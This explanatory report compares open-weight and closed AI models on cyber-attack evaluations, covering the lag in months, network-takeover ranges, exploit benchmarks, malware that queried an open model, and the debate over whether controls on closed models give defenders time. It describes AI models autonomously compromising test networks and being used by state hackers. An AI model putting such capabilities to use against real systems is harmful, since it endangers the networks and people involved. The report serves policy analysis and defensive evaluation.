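To measure the lag, AISI finds the closed model that performed about as well as an open-weight one and compares their release dates. CAISI first combines results from several tests, using a method that also lets examiners compare students who answered different questions. It assumes that a model's chance of solving a task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)),

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, then converts them to a scale on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of success. A model with a 50% chance on some task would have about a 91% chance if it were 400 points better.

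| Open-weight model | Tests | Similar closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI's short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's cyber ranges | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's combined cyber tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI's newer cyber ranges | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months |

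AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It considers its range results weaker evidence than its short-task results because it has fewer ranges. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did not try to maximize their performance.

The lag seems shorter in cybersecurity than in general ability. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2 overall, which puts it six months behind, compared with four in cybersecurity. CAISI also found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

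An estimate of the lag in months covers only closed models that open-weight models have already matched, so it can't show how long the newest closed models will stay ahead. When AISI published its July estimate, no open-weight model had matched the big improvement that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought in April.

The next open-weight models closed much of that gap. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step Last Ones range on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. It scored 32% on ExploitBench but never ran its own code on the target, which the strongest models did for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

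GLM-5.3 came closer still in August. According to Z.ai, it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the model built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, almost as many as Mythos Preview's 56. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says the company started from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and made all the gains in the later stages of training, where cyber ability grew faster than the company expected. The model was less reliable on whole attacks. In tests by the security company Irregular, it completed three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes this as Irregular's best result so far for an openly available model.

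In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concluded that the lag "has broadly held". *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro took over a small company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version of the network, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. These numbers are too small to show which model is better. Kimi refused none of the tasks, even though AISI had not modified it. Each of its successful attacks cost about $42.

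Neither model could complete Zero Energy, the hardened range that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved in every completed run. The best closed models can therefore still carry out attacks that no downloadable model has completed in these tests. As in AISI's earlier ranges, no human defenders tried to stop the attacks.

### Attacks that used open-weight models

In July 2025, CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency response team, reported malware called LAMEHUG that used Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder to generate commands for infected computers. CERT-UA linked the malware with moderate confidence to APT28, a Russian state hacking group. The malware reached the model through an online service, so the attackers were still subject to some outside control. The automated attack system that Google described in November 2026 avoided part of that control by running some of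 its models on local machines.

Evidence of attacks with the newest open-weight models is scarcer. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who argued on October 6 that the lack of serious attacks publicly tied to GLM-5.3, whose weights had been public for more than a month, weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of reported attacks counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weak evidence that nobody was misusing the model. Anthropic found GTG-1002 in its own records, but no company has such records for a model that attackers run privately. Investigators have to find traces on a victim's network or, as Google did, on a server that the attacker left exposed.

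### What defenders gain

Defenders also benefit from the lack of a provider. A company can examine stolen passwords or unreleased code without sending them to anyone, and it can adapt the model to its own systems. A provider's filter can't block its requests halfway through an investigation. No one can take the model away either, whereas the US government's order in June left Fable 5's users without it for more than two weeks.

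Open-weight models are also cheap to run. At advertised prices, AISI estimated that a full-length attempt at one of its cyber ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 on tasks that both always solved. At these prices, a small security team could afford to check its code much more often, but an attacker could also afford many more attempts.

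Open-weight models are good enough for serious defensive work. The security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as leading US models at investigating incidents and finding flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute says the clearest case for open models is that they prevent a concentration of power (Newsroom America, *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants the United States to develop more open models, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei favours more caution. Both companies have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Anthropic sells access to a closed one.

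### Whether controls on closed models buy useful time

Controls on a closed model can seem pointless if a downloadable model will soon match it, because they inconvenience honest customers and delay attackers by only a few months. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that most of the criminal economy isn't held back by any single task, but that private AI agents could transform it by helping with many tasks at once. On this view, a model that every criminal can run matters more than a stronger one that few people can use.

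AISI's reply is that the lag gives defenders "preparation time", in which those with access to the best closed models can find and repair flaws before attackers get similar tools. How much this is worth depends on how fast they make repairs. If defenders work at a steady pace, the share of flaws they fix in time is

repairs per month × months of lag ÷ number of flaws,

up to a maximum of 100%. The following example assumes that a new closed model reveals 1,000 serious flaws on its first day.

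| Repairs per month (invented figures) | 4-month lag | 7-month lag | 10-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| 100 | 40% | 70% | 100% |
| 250 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A team that makes 250 repairs a month finishes within four months and gains nothing from a longer lag. For the slower teams, doubling the repair rate helps as much as doubling the lag. Anthropic had reported more than 5,000 flaws by November, and open-source maintainers fixed about 100 of them a month. At that rate, a seven-month lag would allow about 700 repairs, and Z.ai's two-week delay would have allowed about 50.

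The real benefit is smaller than the table's figures, because a patch protects people only once they install it. If installation takes a month, a four-month lag leaves only three months for writing patches. Publishing a patch can also show attackers where the flaw was, and the system Google described turned new patches into attacks automatically. But defenders can fix the most dangerous flaws first, so patching 40% of the flaws may remove much more than 40% of the danger.

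The time is also less useful against attackers who don't need the newest abilities. Someone who breaks in with stolen passwords and known flaws can already get plenty of help from GLM-5.2, so controls on GPT-6.2 Astra do little to stop them. The controls matter more against attacks that only the best models can carry out, such as taking over a network like Zero Energy. Providers can also still catch attackers who keep using closed models, like those in Anthropic's September report.

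Each new closed model can give defenders another head start if they can use it before attackers have an equivalent. Martin quotes an assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that the abilities of today's best closed models are "likely to become available in open weight models in 2027". If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, a downloadable equivalent of GPT-6 Astra, which Irregular tested in September, could arrive between January and April.
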